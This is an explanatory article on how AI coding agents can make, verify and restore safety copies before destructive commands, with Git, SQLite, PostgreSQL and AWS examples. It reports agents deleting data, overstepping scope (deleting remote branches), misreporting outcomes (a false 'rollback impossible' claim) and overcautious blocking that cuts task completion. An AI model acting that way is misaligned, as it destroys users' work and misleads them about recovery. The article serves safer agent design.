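# Safety copies made by AI agents before destructive operations

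## What a safety copy is and when it is usable

A safety copy is a copy of data that a person or program makes just before an operation that will delete, overwrite or irreversibly change that data, so that the earlier version can be restored if the operation was a mistake. System administrators have made such copies for decades. They matter more now that AI agents, which are language models that run commands on people's computers, can issue many commands in a row without anyone reading each one. If one of those commands deletes the wrong folder, the owner's chance of recovering it depends mostly on what copies existed at that moment.

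### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts through tools, which are programs that run code, edit files or fetch web pages. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, describes the process. The model receives a list of available tools with a description of each. It then generates a tool call, which is a message addressed to one of the tools, such as the shell (the program that runs typed commands). The tool runs, its response is added to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again with that response in its input. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

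The program that carries all this back and forth is the harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and gives Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, as an example. Anthropic treats an agent under test as the model and harness together, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* also counts everything around the model as part of the agent. Here, "agent" means only the model, which selects the next command, and "harness" means the ordinary software that executes it, to distinguish which of them makes a copy.

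In a hypothetical example, a researcher has a project folder called `survey`. It holds her analysis scripts, which she keeps in Git, a program that records successive versions of files. It also holds leftover output and `interviews.db`, a database of forty interviews that she typed in herself. She never added the database to Git, so it is an "untracked" file, and no other copy exists. She asks an agent to tidy the folder.

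### Commands that destroy data

OpenAI gives a similar example of a misunderstood task, in which a user asks for a clean desktop and the model deletes all the files. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its programming models, lists commands that can result from an instruction as mild as "clean the folder", including `rm -rf`, `git clean -xfd` and `git reset --hard`. These commands destroy different things, and `interviews.db` is more exposed to some than to others.

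`rm` removes files on Linux and macOS. According to the manual page *RM(1)*, it doesn't remove directories by default, but the option `-r` removes a directory and everything in it, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. Files deleted on the desktop usually go to a trash folder, where the user can still retrieve them, as Red Hat explains, but `rm` bypasses the trash. An expert can sometimes recover part of a removed file from the disk, but this is unreliable. A small mistake in a path can do great damage. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI attributed several unexpected deletions to a model removing the user's home directory by mistake, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

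Overwriting destroys data without any command that looks like deletion. The usual copy and move commands, `cp` and `mv`, replace an existing file of the same name without warning. If the agent moves an empty test database called `interviews.db` up a level from a subfolder, it replaces the database of the same name that holds the forty interviews, and they are lost.

`git reset --hard` returns the folder to a version that Git has recorded. According to Git's manual, it discards all later changes to tracked files and deletes untracked files only where they stand in the way of tracked ones. As an untracked file, `interviews.db` would therefore normally survive. However, a hard reset deletes a new file that has been staged (marked for inclusion in the next recorded version), as explained in *Re: Git reset --hard with staged changes*, a message on Git's mailing list. An agent that stages everything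 "to be safe" before a hard reset therefore puts `interviews.db` at risk.

`git clean` is the most dangerous command here because its purpose is to remove untracked files. Unless someone has changed the configuration, it refuses to run without either `-n`, which only lists what it would remove, or `-f`, which forces the removal, so an agent can get past this check just by adding `-f`. According to Git's manual, the command also skips files that the user has told Git to ignore and does not descend into untracked directories by default; `-x` and `-d` lift those two limits. If the researcher had put her database on the ignore list, `git clean -f` would have left it alone, but `git clean -xfd` would have removed it.

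`DROP TABLE` is a command in SQL, the standard database language, that deletes a table and all its rows. Running it on `interviews.db` deletes the interviews but leaves the file in place, so checking that the file still exists would not reveal the loss. Some database systems let the user undo the command until the surrounding transaction (a group of changes that take effect together) is final, but after that the interviews can only be recovered from a copy.

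The largest single losses can happen in the cloud, where one call can delete a whole disk. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out virtual disks called volumes. AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS volume* states that after deletion, "its data is gone". A user must detach a volume from its machine before deleting it, which prevents some accidents. But a detached volume also looks abandoned, and the usual reason to delete one, as AWS's *Amazon EBS volume lifecycle* notes, is to stop paying for it. It would therefore be an obvious candidate for deletion by an agent cleaning up unused resources.

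### Five things that people call a backup

People use "backup" loosely for several arrangements that would treat the researcher very differently.

A safety copy is made for one operation, whereas a backup in the strict sense runs on a schedule and usually goes to separate storage. If the researcher's university backed up her laptop every night, and she had typed in three interviews that morning, the backup would restore only thirty-seven of her forty interviews. A safety copy made a minute before the deletion would restore all of them. But the nightly backup would exist even if no one had foreseen the accident.

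A snapshot is a storage system's record of the state of a file system, volume or database at one moment. It can serve as a safety copy if taken just before a risky operation, or as part of a backup if taken on a schedule. AWS describes its snapshots as point-in-time backups. Many file systems keep snapshots on the same disk as the original, which protects against a mistaken `rm` but not against disk failure.

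A checkpoint is a restore point that the harness records automatically during a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code captures one before each user prompt, and the user can rewind to it from a menu. A checkpoint covers only changes that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, not changes made through shell commands. If the agent deletes `interviews.db` with `git clean`, rewinding does not bring it back. If the agent did nothing else, the menu does not offer to restore files.

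A synchronised folder, such as one provided by Dropbox or OneDrive, keeps files identical in several places. Many people regard it as their backup, and it does protect against a stolen laptop, but it also spreads deletions and overwrites to every copy. Suppose `survey` is in such a folder on a researcher's laptop, with other copies on the provider's server and the researcher's office computer. If the agent deletes `interviews.db` on the laptop, the synchronisation program deletes it from the server and then from the office computer. Changes also spread to database replicas, which are live duplicates of a database. A `DROP TABLE` on the original normally reaches the replica within moments.

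Most commercial sync services keep deleted files and older versions for some weeks, which gives some protection when a deletion syncs to every device. That protection comes from the version history, a separate feature with its own time limit, so the owner needs to check that it is switched on and reaches back far enough. An office computer that was offline during the deletion would also still have the file until someone reconnected it.

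### Six conditions of a usable copy

Having a copy does not guarantee that the user can recover the data. A copy is usable if it was made before the destructive operation, is complete and internally consistent, is stored where the operation can't affect it, can be found by the user, and has been shown to restore. For example, an agent might seem responsible when it copies `interviews.db` into a new folder, `survey/backup`, before running `git clean -fd`, but that command can delete the new folder too.

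A safety copy must finish successfully before the destructive command starts. If the disk is full and the copy fails, an agent that sends both commands in one batch may delete the original anyway, even though the copy command comes first. In *Remediation*, the software engineer Vanlightly describes a similar loss, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent kept moving files after its command to create the destination folder had failed.

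A safety copy is complete if it includes everything the command will destroy that nobody can regenerate. `git clean -fd` removes every untracked file, including the leftover output and the database that holds the interviews. If the scripts can produce the output again, the agent only needs to copy the database. Committing all changes to tracked files would have saved the scripts but not the interviews, because the database was never tracked.

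A copy is internally consistent if all its parts come from the same moment. This is automatic for a text file that nobody is editing, but harder for a database. A copying program reads a file from beginning to end, so if the researcher's data-entry program writes to `interviews.db` partway through, the copy can have an old first half and a new second half. An index may then point to missing rows. Some databases also keep the latest changes in a companion file, so a copy of the main file alone lacks them. The agent's copy is consistent if the data-entry program was closed during the copy, which the agent would have to check.

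The plan fails because the command deletes the copy along with the original. `survey/backup` is itself an untracked directory, and the `-d` option extends `git clean` to untracked directories. A copy in a folder outside `survey` would have survived. How far away the copy must be depends on the operation. A copy elsewhere on the same disk survives `git clean` but not the deletion of the whole volume, whereas AWS's *Delete an Amazon EBS snapshot* says that deleting a volume has no effect on the snapshots made from it. Users can delete snapshots by hand, though, so an agent with broad permissions could remove both the volume and its snapshot in two calls. Engineers call everything that one action or one credential can destroy its blast radius. The copy must at least be outside the action's blast radius, but whether it must also be beyond the reach of the agent's credentials is disputed.

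A copy is of little use if the user cannot find it. If the agent puts the file in a temporary directory under a name like `bk_8841` and never mentions it, the researcher may discover the loss a week later, after the system has emptied that directory. She needs to know where the copy is, when it was made and how to restore it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly recommends that a model document its actions clearly and outline how to reverse them. If the agent had staged the database in Git and then reset, Git would still hold the contents for a while as a nameless object in its internal storage. An experienced user could recover them, but our researcher would conclude that her interviews were gone. Wrong information can do as much harm as none. Vanlightly recalls a case in which an agent from the company Replit told a user that a rollback was impossible, and the user tried it anyway and got his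 database back.

The best proof that a safety copy works is a restore test, which is a trial recovery. Without one, an empty or truncated copy is hard to tell from a good one until someone needs it. For one small file, it takes seconds to open the copy in the database program, count the forty interviews and read one or two. Comparing the copy with the original byte by byte is weaker evidence, because a perfect copy of a damaged file is still damaged. An agent's message that it has made a backup is weaker still. In its guidance on testing agents, Anthropic notes that an agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For a safety copy, the outcome is whether the data can be restored.

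### What a copy cannot bring back

Even a copy that meets all six conditions restores only stored data. Suppose one of the leftover scripts in `survey` emails each participant a thank-you note and pays out a ten-euro voucher, and the agent runs it to find out whether anyone still needs it. Restoring the folder won't recall the forty emails or reverse the payments. Vanlightly notes that an email read by the wrong recipient "can't be unread". The researcher can apologize or ask for the money back, but these are new actions that depend on other people's cooperation.

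Restoring can make matters worse in such a case. If the script logged the vouchers it paid in the same folder, restoring the folder erases the record of those payments, and the next run pays everyone a second time. A restore also removes any good work people have done in the same files since the copy was made.

Many tasks affect both stored data and things outside it, and these effects need different precautions. In OpenAI's example of a mailbox clean-up, the model offers to archive old promotional messages instead of deleting them, so they stay recoverable. It also offers to show the user the list of newsletters before unsubscribing from them, since a copy of the mailbox could not reverse that step.

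### Who should make the copy

There are three main views on who or what should make the safety copy. The first is that the agent should, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* points this way when it lists "backing up state before irreversible steps" among a model's possible precautions. The second is that the harness should, because it can record a restore point automatically, whatever command the model selects. The third is to use a backup system that the agent cannot alter or delete, which is consistent with Vanlightly's call for recovery mechanisms separate from the agent.

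## The case for agents making the copy themselves

Just before a destructive command runs, the agent's input contains the user's request, the agent's plan and the contents of the files it has read. The harness has the same text because it assembles that input, but ordinary software can't work out from the text which data the user would miss. A nightly backup program normally has none of this information.

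The text of a command often doesn't show what it will destroy. Prisma, a company that makes database tools for programmers, warns in its documentation that its `db migrate` command runs destructive operations without asking for confirmation. A migration is a prepared change to a database's structure, and the instructions that delete data are in a separate file. A harness that checks only the words `db migrate` can't detect whether a column will be deleted, but an agent that wrote the migration can. Prisma's example drops a column of display names, and its instructions tell the developer to copy the values somewhere first if anyone still needs them. An agent can copy just that column, which may take a second, while software without this information would have to copy the whole database or nothing.

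An agent can usually copy anything it can destroy. Docker, which makes software for isolating programs, points out that an agent in a developer's shell can do whatever that shell can do. If it can drop a table in a production database, it can normally export the table too, and an agent that can delete a cloud volume can often take a snapshot of it. But permission to delete doesn't always come with permission to copy. On Linux and macOS, permission to delete a file depends on the folder that holds it, so an agent may be able to delete a file it can't read. Cloud accounts also grant permission to delete and permission to take snapshots separately. If the agent lacks the permission it needs, the copy fails, and the agent should treat that as a reason to stop.

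This reach is most valuable where the harness offers no undo, as with shell commands that automatic checkpoints miss. Prisma's protection has a similar gap. It makes an agent get the user's consent before running Prisma's destructive commands, but Prisma acknowledges that the agent can still run `DROP TABLE` through an ordinary SQL client. Prisma tries to address this with a written rule for the agent, which only helps if the agent follows it. In the forum thread *Rule*, a user of the programming tool Cursor complains that the agent seemed to ignore repeated instructions to comment code out before deleting it.

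The agent's copy is also usually more recent than a scheduled backup. Another reason to copy first, given by OpenAI, is that a plan can fail or the system can shut down partway through. An agent that stops halfway through converting a table leaves a mixture of old and new rows, and a copy made before the first step lets the user restart from the original table.

A working backup can make an otherwise irreversible deletion reversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that revise their work as they go, gives "deleted unique data without backup" as an example of an irreversible action.

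### Advice to copy first

The most complete practical guide is Panaversity's *The Safety-First Pattern*, a lesson in its Agent Factory teaching text. It teaches users to have the agent make a backup, verify it, and only then make changes. In the lesson's example, a user wants to reorganise a Downloads folder. The agent asks which files are important, copies 47 PDFs and 89 recently modified files to a dated folder, and compares the file counts before moving anything. The lesson also recommends committing code before restructuring it, exporting a database before modifying it, and taking a snapshot before changing system settings.

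The order is sound, but the example has two weaknesses. Matching file counts would not reveal a truncated file. The user also chose to copy only PDFs and files modified in the last thirty days, which would miss `interviews.db` if the researcher had last edited it two months ago. It is safer to copy whatever the next command will destroy, which `git clean -n` can list. The lesson is better on failed copies. In one scenario, the agent copies 134 of 136 files and reports two permission errors. Panaversity warns that a backup that fails silently is worse than none because it gives false confidence.

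Individual users have arrived at similar rules. m3au, a developer who wrote standing instructions for agents after an `rm -rf` accident, tells them to list a folder's contents before deleting anything and to prefer moving files to the trash or backing them up. The newsletter Explained Without Fluff recommends archiving, verifying and then deleting. These rules come from personal experience, and neither source measures how much loss they prevent.

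### When a copy is worth its cost

A copy before every deletion would sometimes cost more than it saves. A rough rule is to copy if

p × L × (1 − b) × r > c + s

where

- p is the chance that the operation destroys something the user wants;
- L is the size of that loss;
- b is the chance that existing means of recovery already cover it;
- r is the chance that the new copy restores it;
- c is the cost of the copy in time and disk space;
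- s is the expected harm from having an extra copy, for example if it exposes private data.

The left side is the expected loss that the new copy prevents. Every quantity except the three probabilities must be in the same unit, such as hours of work.

Suppose a deletion has a 0.5% chance of destroying something wanted that would take 40 hours to replace. The expected loss is 12 minutes. If there is an even chance that an existing backup covers it, 6 minutes remain, and a copy that works nine times in ten saves 5.4 of them. Leaving s aside, a ten-second file copy is clearly worth making and a 17-minute database dump is not. With the same probabilities, the dump becomes worth making when the loss would be about 126 hours, and at 1,000 hours the expected saving is 135 minutes. But if r is zero, meaning the copy cannot undo the loss, even the ten-second copy is wasted, however large the loss.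 This is true of a copy placed in `survey/backup` just before `git clean -fd`, or a copy of a mailbox made to protect against sending the wrong email.

These numbers are illustrative, and c in particular depends on who is waiting. A 17-minute dump that runs while the user does something else may take only a minute of her attention, and would then be worth making even to guard against the 40-hour loss.

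Multiplying the probabilities assumes that they are independent. Strictly, b should be the chance that existing recovery works when the agent has destroyed something wanted, and r the chance that the new copy works when existing recovery has failed. Both can differ a lot from the overall averages. If the new copy is on the same disk as the existing snapshots, one deletion can remove both, so r is lower than the new copy's overall success rate.

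Agents can misjudge b in either direction. After the Replit agent wrongly ruled out a rollback, a Replit vice-president told IT Brew (2025) that the database had snapshots and that the user could roll it back in a click. Before a deletion, that error would only lead to an unnecessary copy. The opposite error does more harm. In *Human Responsibility in AI Collaboration*, the blogger monlo describes losing work because the agent assumed that backups existed while monlo assumed that the agent would ask. monlo took about an hour to piece most of the work together from the terminal history. An agent that can't confirm a backup should therefore set b to zero, which in the 40-hour example doubles the expected saving to 10.8 minutes.

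The value of r depends on more than whether the copy is intact. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the changed version. It also treats an operation as having no copy unless the copy is confirmed before the operation starts. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the whole file from the copy erased the later edit in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one. When both edits were on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. Four artificial files can't show how often this happens, but they do show that r can fall as people keep working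 after the copy is made.

There is little evidence on p. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of nearly a million sampled tool calls were irreversible. This differs from p because it includes actions that the user wanted and actions that a copy could not undo, such as Anthropic's example of emailing a customer. Anthropic also used its own model to classify the calls. Still, if irreversible steps are anywhere near that rare, it is practical for an agent to consider making a copy before each one.

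### Asking the user or leaving the data alone

The agent could instead ask first. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction for developers that tells Claude to ask before deleting files or branches, dropping tables or running `git reset --hard`. In the 40-hour example, if a question takes a minute of the user's time and she catches half of the mistakes, asking saves 3 minutes of expected loss for one minute of attention. The ten-second copy is a better use of time, but asking is much better than the 17-minute dump. Asking is also better than copying when a copy can't restore what matters, or when the user can answer at a glance. The researcher would see immediately that `interviews.db` isn't leftover output.

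However, a question only protects a user who reads it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from Anthropic, reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. That doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may deserve approval, but Anthropic also reports that people stop paying close attention after many prompts. OpenAI also warns that confirmations for trivial actions can train users to approve everything. Long tasks make this worse. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step becomes impractical. An agent can make a copy without anyone present, so for a routine deletion within the task, a local copy that takes little time or storage is usually better than a question.

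It is less clear how many questions copying can replace. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval policy to recordings of earlier agent runs. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the policy would have required 1,904 questions to the user, and allowing safety copies eliminated one of them. But their simulation allowed copies only for certain additions to files, and the recordings came from tests of office and customer-service tasks. An agent that mostly edits and deletes local files could avoid far more questions.

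Leaving the data alone is best when the task doesn't require deleting it. In the 40-hour example, an expected loss of 0.6 minutes remains even after a good copy, and making the copy also takes time. The deletion should be worth more than the two combined, but removing a small database that the agent doesn't recognise gains the researcher almost nothing. Anthropic likewise tells developers to instruct Claude not to discard unfamiliar files that may be work in progress.

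But an agent that avoids every irreversible step will leave legitimate work undone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested a program that blocks an agent's action unless the program can find a sufficiently reliable way to reverse it. On simulated customer-service tasks in three domains with six models, the average task score rose in only eight of the eighteen combinations of model and domain. The small model Qwen3-8B rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on airline tasks, while the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on retail tasks. The score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so some of the blocking may have been worthwhile, but the loss of useful work was large.

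### Permission is a separate question

A copy makes a mistake easier to repair, but it doesn't give the agent permission to delete anything. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in Git) and the agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only local ones. With a copy, someone could have restored the branches, but until then anyone else who used them would have found them missing, and the user would still not have approved the deletion. OpenAI requires its models to stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest. Kang and colleagues caution that their reversibility score does not measure whether the user has authorised an action.

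The copy must also stay within that scope, since it uses space and may put data somewhere the user didn't choose. In Panaversity's lesson, two files fail to copy and the user tells the agent to fix the permissions. The agent may then change the access rights or use administrator powers. An agent that did this without being asked would exceed its authority, even though it was taking a precaution.

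It makes sense to have both a copy and permission before a large deletion. Explained Without Fluff describes how its author chose "plan first, no deletions yet", read what would happen to every file, and only then told the agent to proceed.

### When the agent's own judgment has failed

The main objection is that the agent whose judgment failed also chooses what to copy. Vanlightly argues that agents may be unreliable at repairing their own mistakes, because whatever caused the mistake can also spoil the repair. The same applies to copies. An agent that mistakes `interviews.db` for leftover output will delete it and, for the same reason, leave it out of the copy. The rule's r is therefore much lower when the agent is wrong than it is in general.

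This is a good objection to relying on the agent's copy alone, but it is a weak argument against making a quick copy. When the expected loss is 6 minutes, a ten-second copy is worth making if r is above about 3%. The greater danger is that a poor copy encourages carelessness. Suppose that r is only 20%, and that p doubles to 1% because the agent deletes more freely when it has a copy. The expected loss is then 9.6 minutes, compared with 6 minutes without a copy.

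An agent can avoid some of these shared errors by not judging which files are valuable. If it copies everything on the deletion list, the copy will include the database even though the agent thinks it is rubbish. The agent should also copy exactly the path it is going to delete. If that path is the user's whole home directory, the copy will be enormous, which should alert the agent to the mistake. After copying, it should check the copy rather than the original. In the Gemini case that Vanlightly describes, the agent looked at the original folder after moving the files, found it empty and concluded that the move had worked. If it had listed the destination folder, it would have discovered that the folder did not exist.

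None of this helps if the agent doesn't realise that an operation is destructive. An agent that hasn't noticed an existing `interviews.db` in the destination folder has no reason to make a copy before running `mv`. The user also can't count on a copy from an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. Automatic copies could cover some of these cases. *Parallax* (2026), for example, proposes a system that takes a snapshot before any action it classifies as destructive, including file overwrites.

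## How an agent copies files, code, tables and volumes

Automatic snapshots and an agent's own copies rely on the same mechanisms. An agent can copy files, record code in Git, export a database table, take a snapshot of a volume, or move items to a temporary holding directory instead of deleting them. Each method leaves something out, and an agent that doesn't know what is missing can run a command that looks correct and still lose the data it meant to protect.

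In the examples, the agent copies the researcher's data to `~/safety`, where `~` means her home directory. This folder is outside the `survey` folder but on the same disk, and the agent can still access it.

### Files

To copy one file, the agent can run:

```
mkdir ~/safety/1405 && cp -a ~/survey/interviews.db ~/safety/1405/
```

`mkdir` creates a new folder, named here after the time of day. It fails if the folder already exists, and `&&` starts the copy only if `mkdir` succeeded, so this command can't overwrite an earlier safety copy. The option `-a` copies folders with their contents and keeps dates, permissions and links. But an ordinary account can't assign files to someone else, so its copies of a colleague's files will belong to that account, not to the colleague.

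If the next command is `git clean -fd`, the agent can copy exactly what that command would delete by running this inside `survey`:

```
git ls-files -z --others --exclude-standard |
  xargs -0 cp -a --parents -t ~/safety/1405
```

The first line lists the untracked files that Git isn't ignoring. The second copies them and keeps their folder paths, so two files called `output.csv` don't collide. Before running `git clean -fdx`, the agent should leave out `--exclude-standard` so that the list includes ignored files too. On macOS, `cp` lacks `--parents` and `-t`, so the agent needs another tool, such as `rsync`.

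A safety copy is worthless if it contains only a symbolic link, which is a small file that points to another file. Suppose `interviews.db` is a link to the real database on a shared drive. `cp -a` copies the link, so the safety copy points to the same database as the original. If the agent then runs a script that empties the database, the safety copy will point to an empty database. Adding `-L` makes `cp` copy the file that the link points to.

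`cp -l` has a similar weakness. It finishes almost instantly because it only gives the existing data a second name. This protects against `rm`, which removes one name, but a program that edits the file in place changes the data under both names.

A copy-on-write copy is about as fast and survives such edits. At first, the copy and the original share the same blocks of data on the disk. When a program changes one of the files, the file system writes the new version of the block somewhere else and updates only that file's pointers. The other file keeps the old block. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) describes this mechanism in Btrfs, a Linux file system. The command on Linux is:

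```
cp -a --reflink=always ~/survey ~/safety/1405/
```

`cp --reflink=always` fails if the file system can't share blocks, while `--reflink=auto`, the default in recent GNU versions, makes an ordinary copy instead. Btrfs can share blocks, but ext4, the standard file system on many Linux machines, cannot. On a Mac, the equivalent command is `cp -c`. Like a snapshot on the same disk, a copy that shares blocks doesn't protect against disk failure.

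An ordinary copy of a file in use can mix old and new contents. On Linux, a copy-on-write copy captures a single file at one moment, but `cp` copies a database and its companion file one after the other, so the two copies can come from different moments. The agent can run `lsof ~/survey/interviews.db` to see which programs have the database open, then ask the researcher to close them.

To check a copied folder, the agent can run `diff -r ~/survey ~/safety/1405/survey`. This prints nothing if the contents match, though it doesn't compare permissions. *When AI Agents Delete Files* recommends a trial restore, which means putting a file from the copy in a new location, opening it, and comparing its SHA-256 hash with that of the original. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes.

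Restoring the whole folder by reversing the copy command could overwrite work done since. It is safer to restore only missing files:

```
cp -an ~/safety/1405/survey/. ~/survey/
```

Here `-n` skips every file that already exists. If a file is damaged rather than missing, the agent should restore the old version under a new name, such as `interviews-restored.db`, so that the researcher can compare it with the damaged one.

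An agent also shouldn't assume it can retype a lost file from its context (the text in the model's input). In a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces, a user describes how GitHub Copilot garbled a file, deleted it and tried to recreate it "from memory", but its context no longer held enough of the original.

### Code in Git

Git offers two quick ways to save unfinished work. `git stash` stores it on a separate list and returns the folder to the last recorded version. A temporary commit records it as a version like any other. Which files they save depends on the options:

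| Command | Changes to tracked scripts | `interviews.db`, untracked | `interviews.db`, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git stash push` | saved | not saved | not saved |
| `git stash push -u` | saved | saved | not saved |
| `git stash push -a` | saved | saved | saved |
| `git add -A`, then `git commit` | saved | saved | not saved |

An agent that runs a plain `git stash` before `git clean -fd` therefore saves the scripts and then deletes the interviews. Using `-a` every time would prevent this, but it would also stash downloaded libraries and files that contain passwords.

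A stash removes what it saves from the folder. After `git stash push -u`, `interviews.db` disappears from `survey` until someone restores it, which may alarm the researcher or break a program that is using it. To keep the files in place, the agent has to put them back immediately:

```
git stash push -u -m "before tidying survey"
git stash apply --index
```

`apply` restores the files and keeps the stash, and `--index` also restores the record of which changes were staged. If there is nothing to save, the first command creates no stash but still reports success. The second command then applies whatever older stash is at the top of the list, which may contain changes the researcher put aside months ago. The agent should run `git stash list` between the two commands and look for its own message.

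Stashes are also easy to lose. `git stash pop` restores the latest one and deletes it if the restore succeeds, `git stash drop` deletes one without restoring it, and `git stash clear` deletes them all. Git numbers stashes from the newest, so `stash@{0}` becomes `stash@{1}` when someone makes another, and an agent that noted the old number can drop the wrong one. This is more likely when several agents work in separate Git worktrees, which are extra working folders attached to the same repository, because all the worktrees share one list of stashes. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests programming agents on tasks that include dropping an old stash. It varies how clearly the instructions identify the target, down to phrases like "the old one".

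A dropped stash may still be recoverable. `git fsck --unreachable` lists objects that no branch or stash refers to, and `git stash store` can put the right one back on the stash list. But Git's routine clean-up removes such objects once they are about two weeks old, normally counting from when Git wrote them. The next clean-up could delete a stash made in August and dropped in October.

A temporary branch is safer because it has a fixed name. The obvious way to make one is to create a branch, commit everything there and switch back. But switching back removes `interviews.db` from the folder, since Git now tracks the file on the new branch and the old branch doesn't contain it. This version leaves the folder as it was:

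```
git add -A && git commit -m "Safety copy" &&
  git branch safety-1405 && git reset HEAD~1
```

It records everything, gives the new version the name `safety-1405`, and moves the current branch back one step. Without `--hard`, `git reset` doesn't change the files, so `interviews.db` is again an ordinary untracked file. Each `&&` is important because if the commit failed and the reset ran anyway, the branch would move back past a version the researcher had recorded herself.

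The new branch lacks ignored files unless the agent adds them by name with `git add -f`. Git also doesn't record empty folders, file dates or most permissions. If the folder contains another Git repository, Git records only which version of that repository was in use. These omissions rarely affect scripts but can matter for a server's configuration files.

To verify the copy, the agent can extract the database and open it:

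```
git show safety-1405:interviews.db > /tmp/check.db
```

The agent restores `interviews.db` by running `git restore --source=safety-1405 -- interviews.db`. For an untracked file in a stash, the source is `'stash@{0}^3'`, because Git keeps untracked files in a separate part of the stash.

Frequent commits have saved users' work. One participant in the Hacker News discussion had told Claude to commit after every terminal command. Asked to fix something else, Claude tried to remove an unused function but deleted the whole source file. It noticed and undid the change with what the user thought was the wrong command, which worked only because of the recent commit. Another participant's agent discarded a commit with `git reset --hard HEAD~1`, and he recovered it by searching for commits that no longer belonged to any branch. But a third participant points out that an agent can delete the `.git`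 folder as easily as any other. That folder holds the repository's stashes, branches and history, so `rm -rf survey` would destroy them along with the files.

### Database tables

SQLite, the most common system for single-file databases like `interviews.db`, has its own copy command:

```
sqlite3 ~/survey/interviews.db ".backup /home/ana/safety/1405/interviews.db"
```

This works while the data-entry program is open and includes recent changes still in the companion file. On the copy, `PRAGMA integrity_check` checks for structural damage, and `SELECT count(*) FROM interviews` should return 40. To restore the database, the researcher closes the data-entry program and runs `.restore` with the path of the copy.

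Larger databases run on a server that many people use at once. Suppose the university moves the interviews to PostgreSQL, a widely used system of this type, in a database called `fieldwork`. It has one table of interviews and one of participants, and each interview refers to a participant. The agent can export everything to a dump, which is a file from which PostgreSQL can rebuild the contents:

```
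pg_dump -Fc -f ~/safety/1405/fieldwork.dump fieldwork
```

`pg_dump` writes out the table definitions and rows as they stood when it started. Other people can keep working during the dump, but it does not include changes they make during that time.

Adding `-t interviews` to `pg_dump` exports just that table, which is quicker but may not save everything needed for a restore. The dump includes the table's indexes and constraints (rules such as "no two interviews may have the same number"), but not other objects it depends on, such as the participants table. `DROP TABLE interviews CASCADE` also removes any views (saved queries) based on the table, and a dump of the table alone can't restore them. If the full database is too large to export, the agent can dump the one table and use `pg_dump --schema-only` to save the definitions of everything else. Neither dump contains user accounts, because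 they are shared across the server's databases.

`pg_restore --list fieldwork.dump` prints a table of contents, which shows that the file is a readable dump but doesn't test the rows. A proper test loads it into an empty database:

```
createdb restore_test
pg_restore --exit-on-error -d restore_test ~/safety/1405/fieldwork.dump
psql -d restore_test -c "SELECT count(*) FROM interviews"
```

This test database is also a good place to restore from. If someone deleted three interviews by mistake, the agent can copy those three rows back and leave the rest of `fieldwork` alone. Loading the whole dump into the live database with `--clean` would first drop the existing tables, along with everything people had entered since the dump. When restoring a single table, `pg_restore -t` leaves out its indexes and constraints even if they are in the file, although `pg_dump -t` includes them. To restore them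 as well, the agent can save the output of `pg_restore --list`, delete the lines it doesn't need and pass the edited list to `pg_restore -L`.

A copy inside the same database takes one command:

```
CREATE TABLE interviews_1405 AS TABLE interviews;
```

The new table has the same columns and rows as the original, but no indexes, constraints, default values or triggers (small programs that the database runs when data changes). If the agent drops the original and renames the copy to take its place, searches may be slow and the database will accept two interviews with the same number, even though everything may seem to work. PostgreSQL can copy more of the structure with `CREATE TABLE interviews_1405 (LIKE interviews INCLUDING ALL)`, after which the agent has to copy the rows separately. Even then, the new table lacks triggers and foreign keys, the rules that tie each interview to an existing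 participant.

This kind of copy is therefore most useful when the original table will survive, for example before a command that deletes or changes many rows. The agent can then put back whatever is missing:

```
INSERT INTO interviews
SELECT * FROM interviews_1405 c
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM interviews i WHERE i.id = c.id);
```

In Prisma's example of deleting a column of display names, the copy should include each user's identifier so that the names can be matched to users. If the task is to remove a whole table, renaming it to `interviews_old` is better than copying it, because the indexes, constraints and triggers stay attached. A command that drops the whole database also destroys every copy inside it.

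The agent shouldn't copy a PostgreSQL server's data folder while the server is running. The server writes each change to a log before it updates the table files, and it records separately which changes are final. Copying thousands of files can take minutes, so the copied log may lack the entries needed to make the copied tables consistent. *When AI Agents Delete Files* warns that a database restored from such a copy won't start. It might also start but return wrong results, which is worse because nobody would be looking for the damage. Copying only one table's files doesn't work either, because PostgreSQL can't interpret them without the separate record of final changes. The agent can stop the server before copying the folder, or use `pg_basebackup`, PostgreSQL's tool for copying a running server.

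*When AI Agents Delete Files* also recommends `mongodump` for MongoDB databases. On a busy server, though, `mongodump` needs the `--oplog` option to produce an export that reflects a single moment.

### Volumes

A volume can hold many databases and folders, so before deleting one, the agent should take a snapshot of all of it. On AWS, the commands are:

```
aws ec2 create-snapshot --volume-id vol-0abc --description "before cleanup"
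aws ec2 wait snapshot-completed --snapshot-ids snap-0def
```

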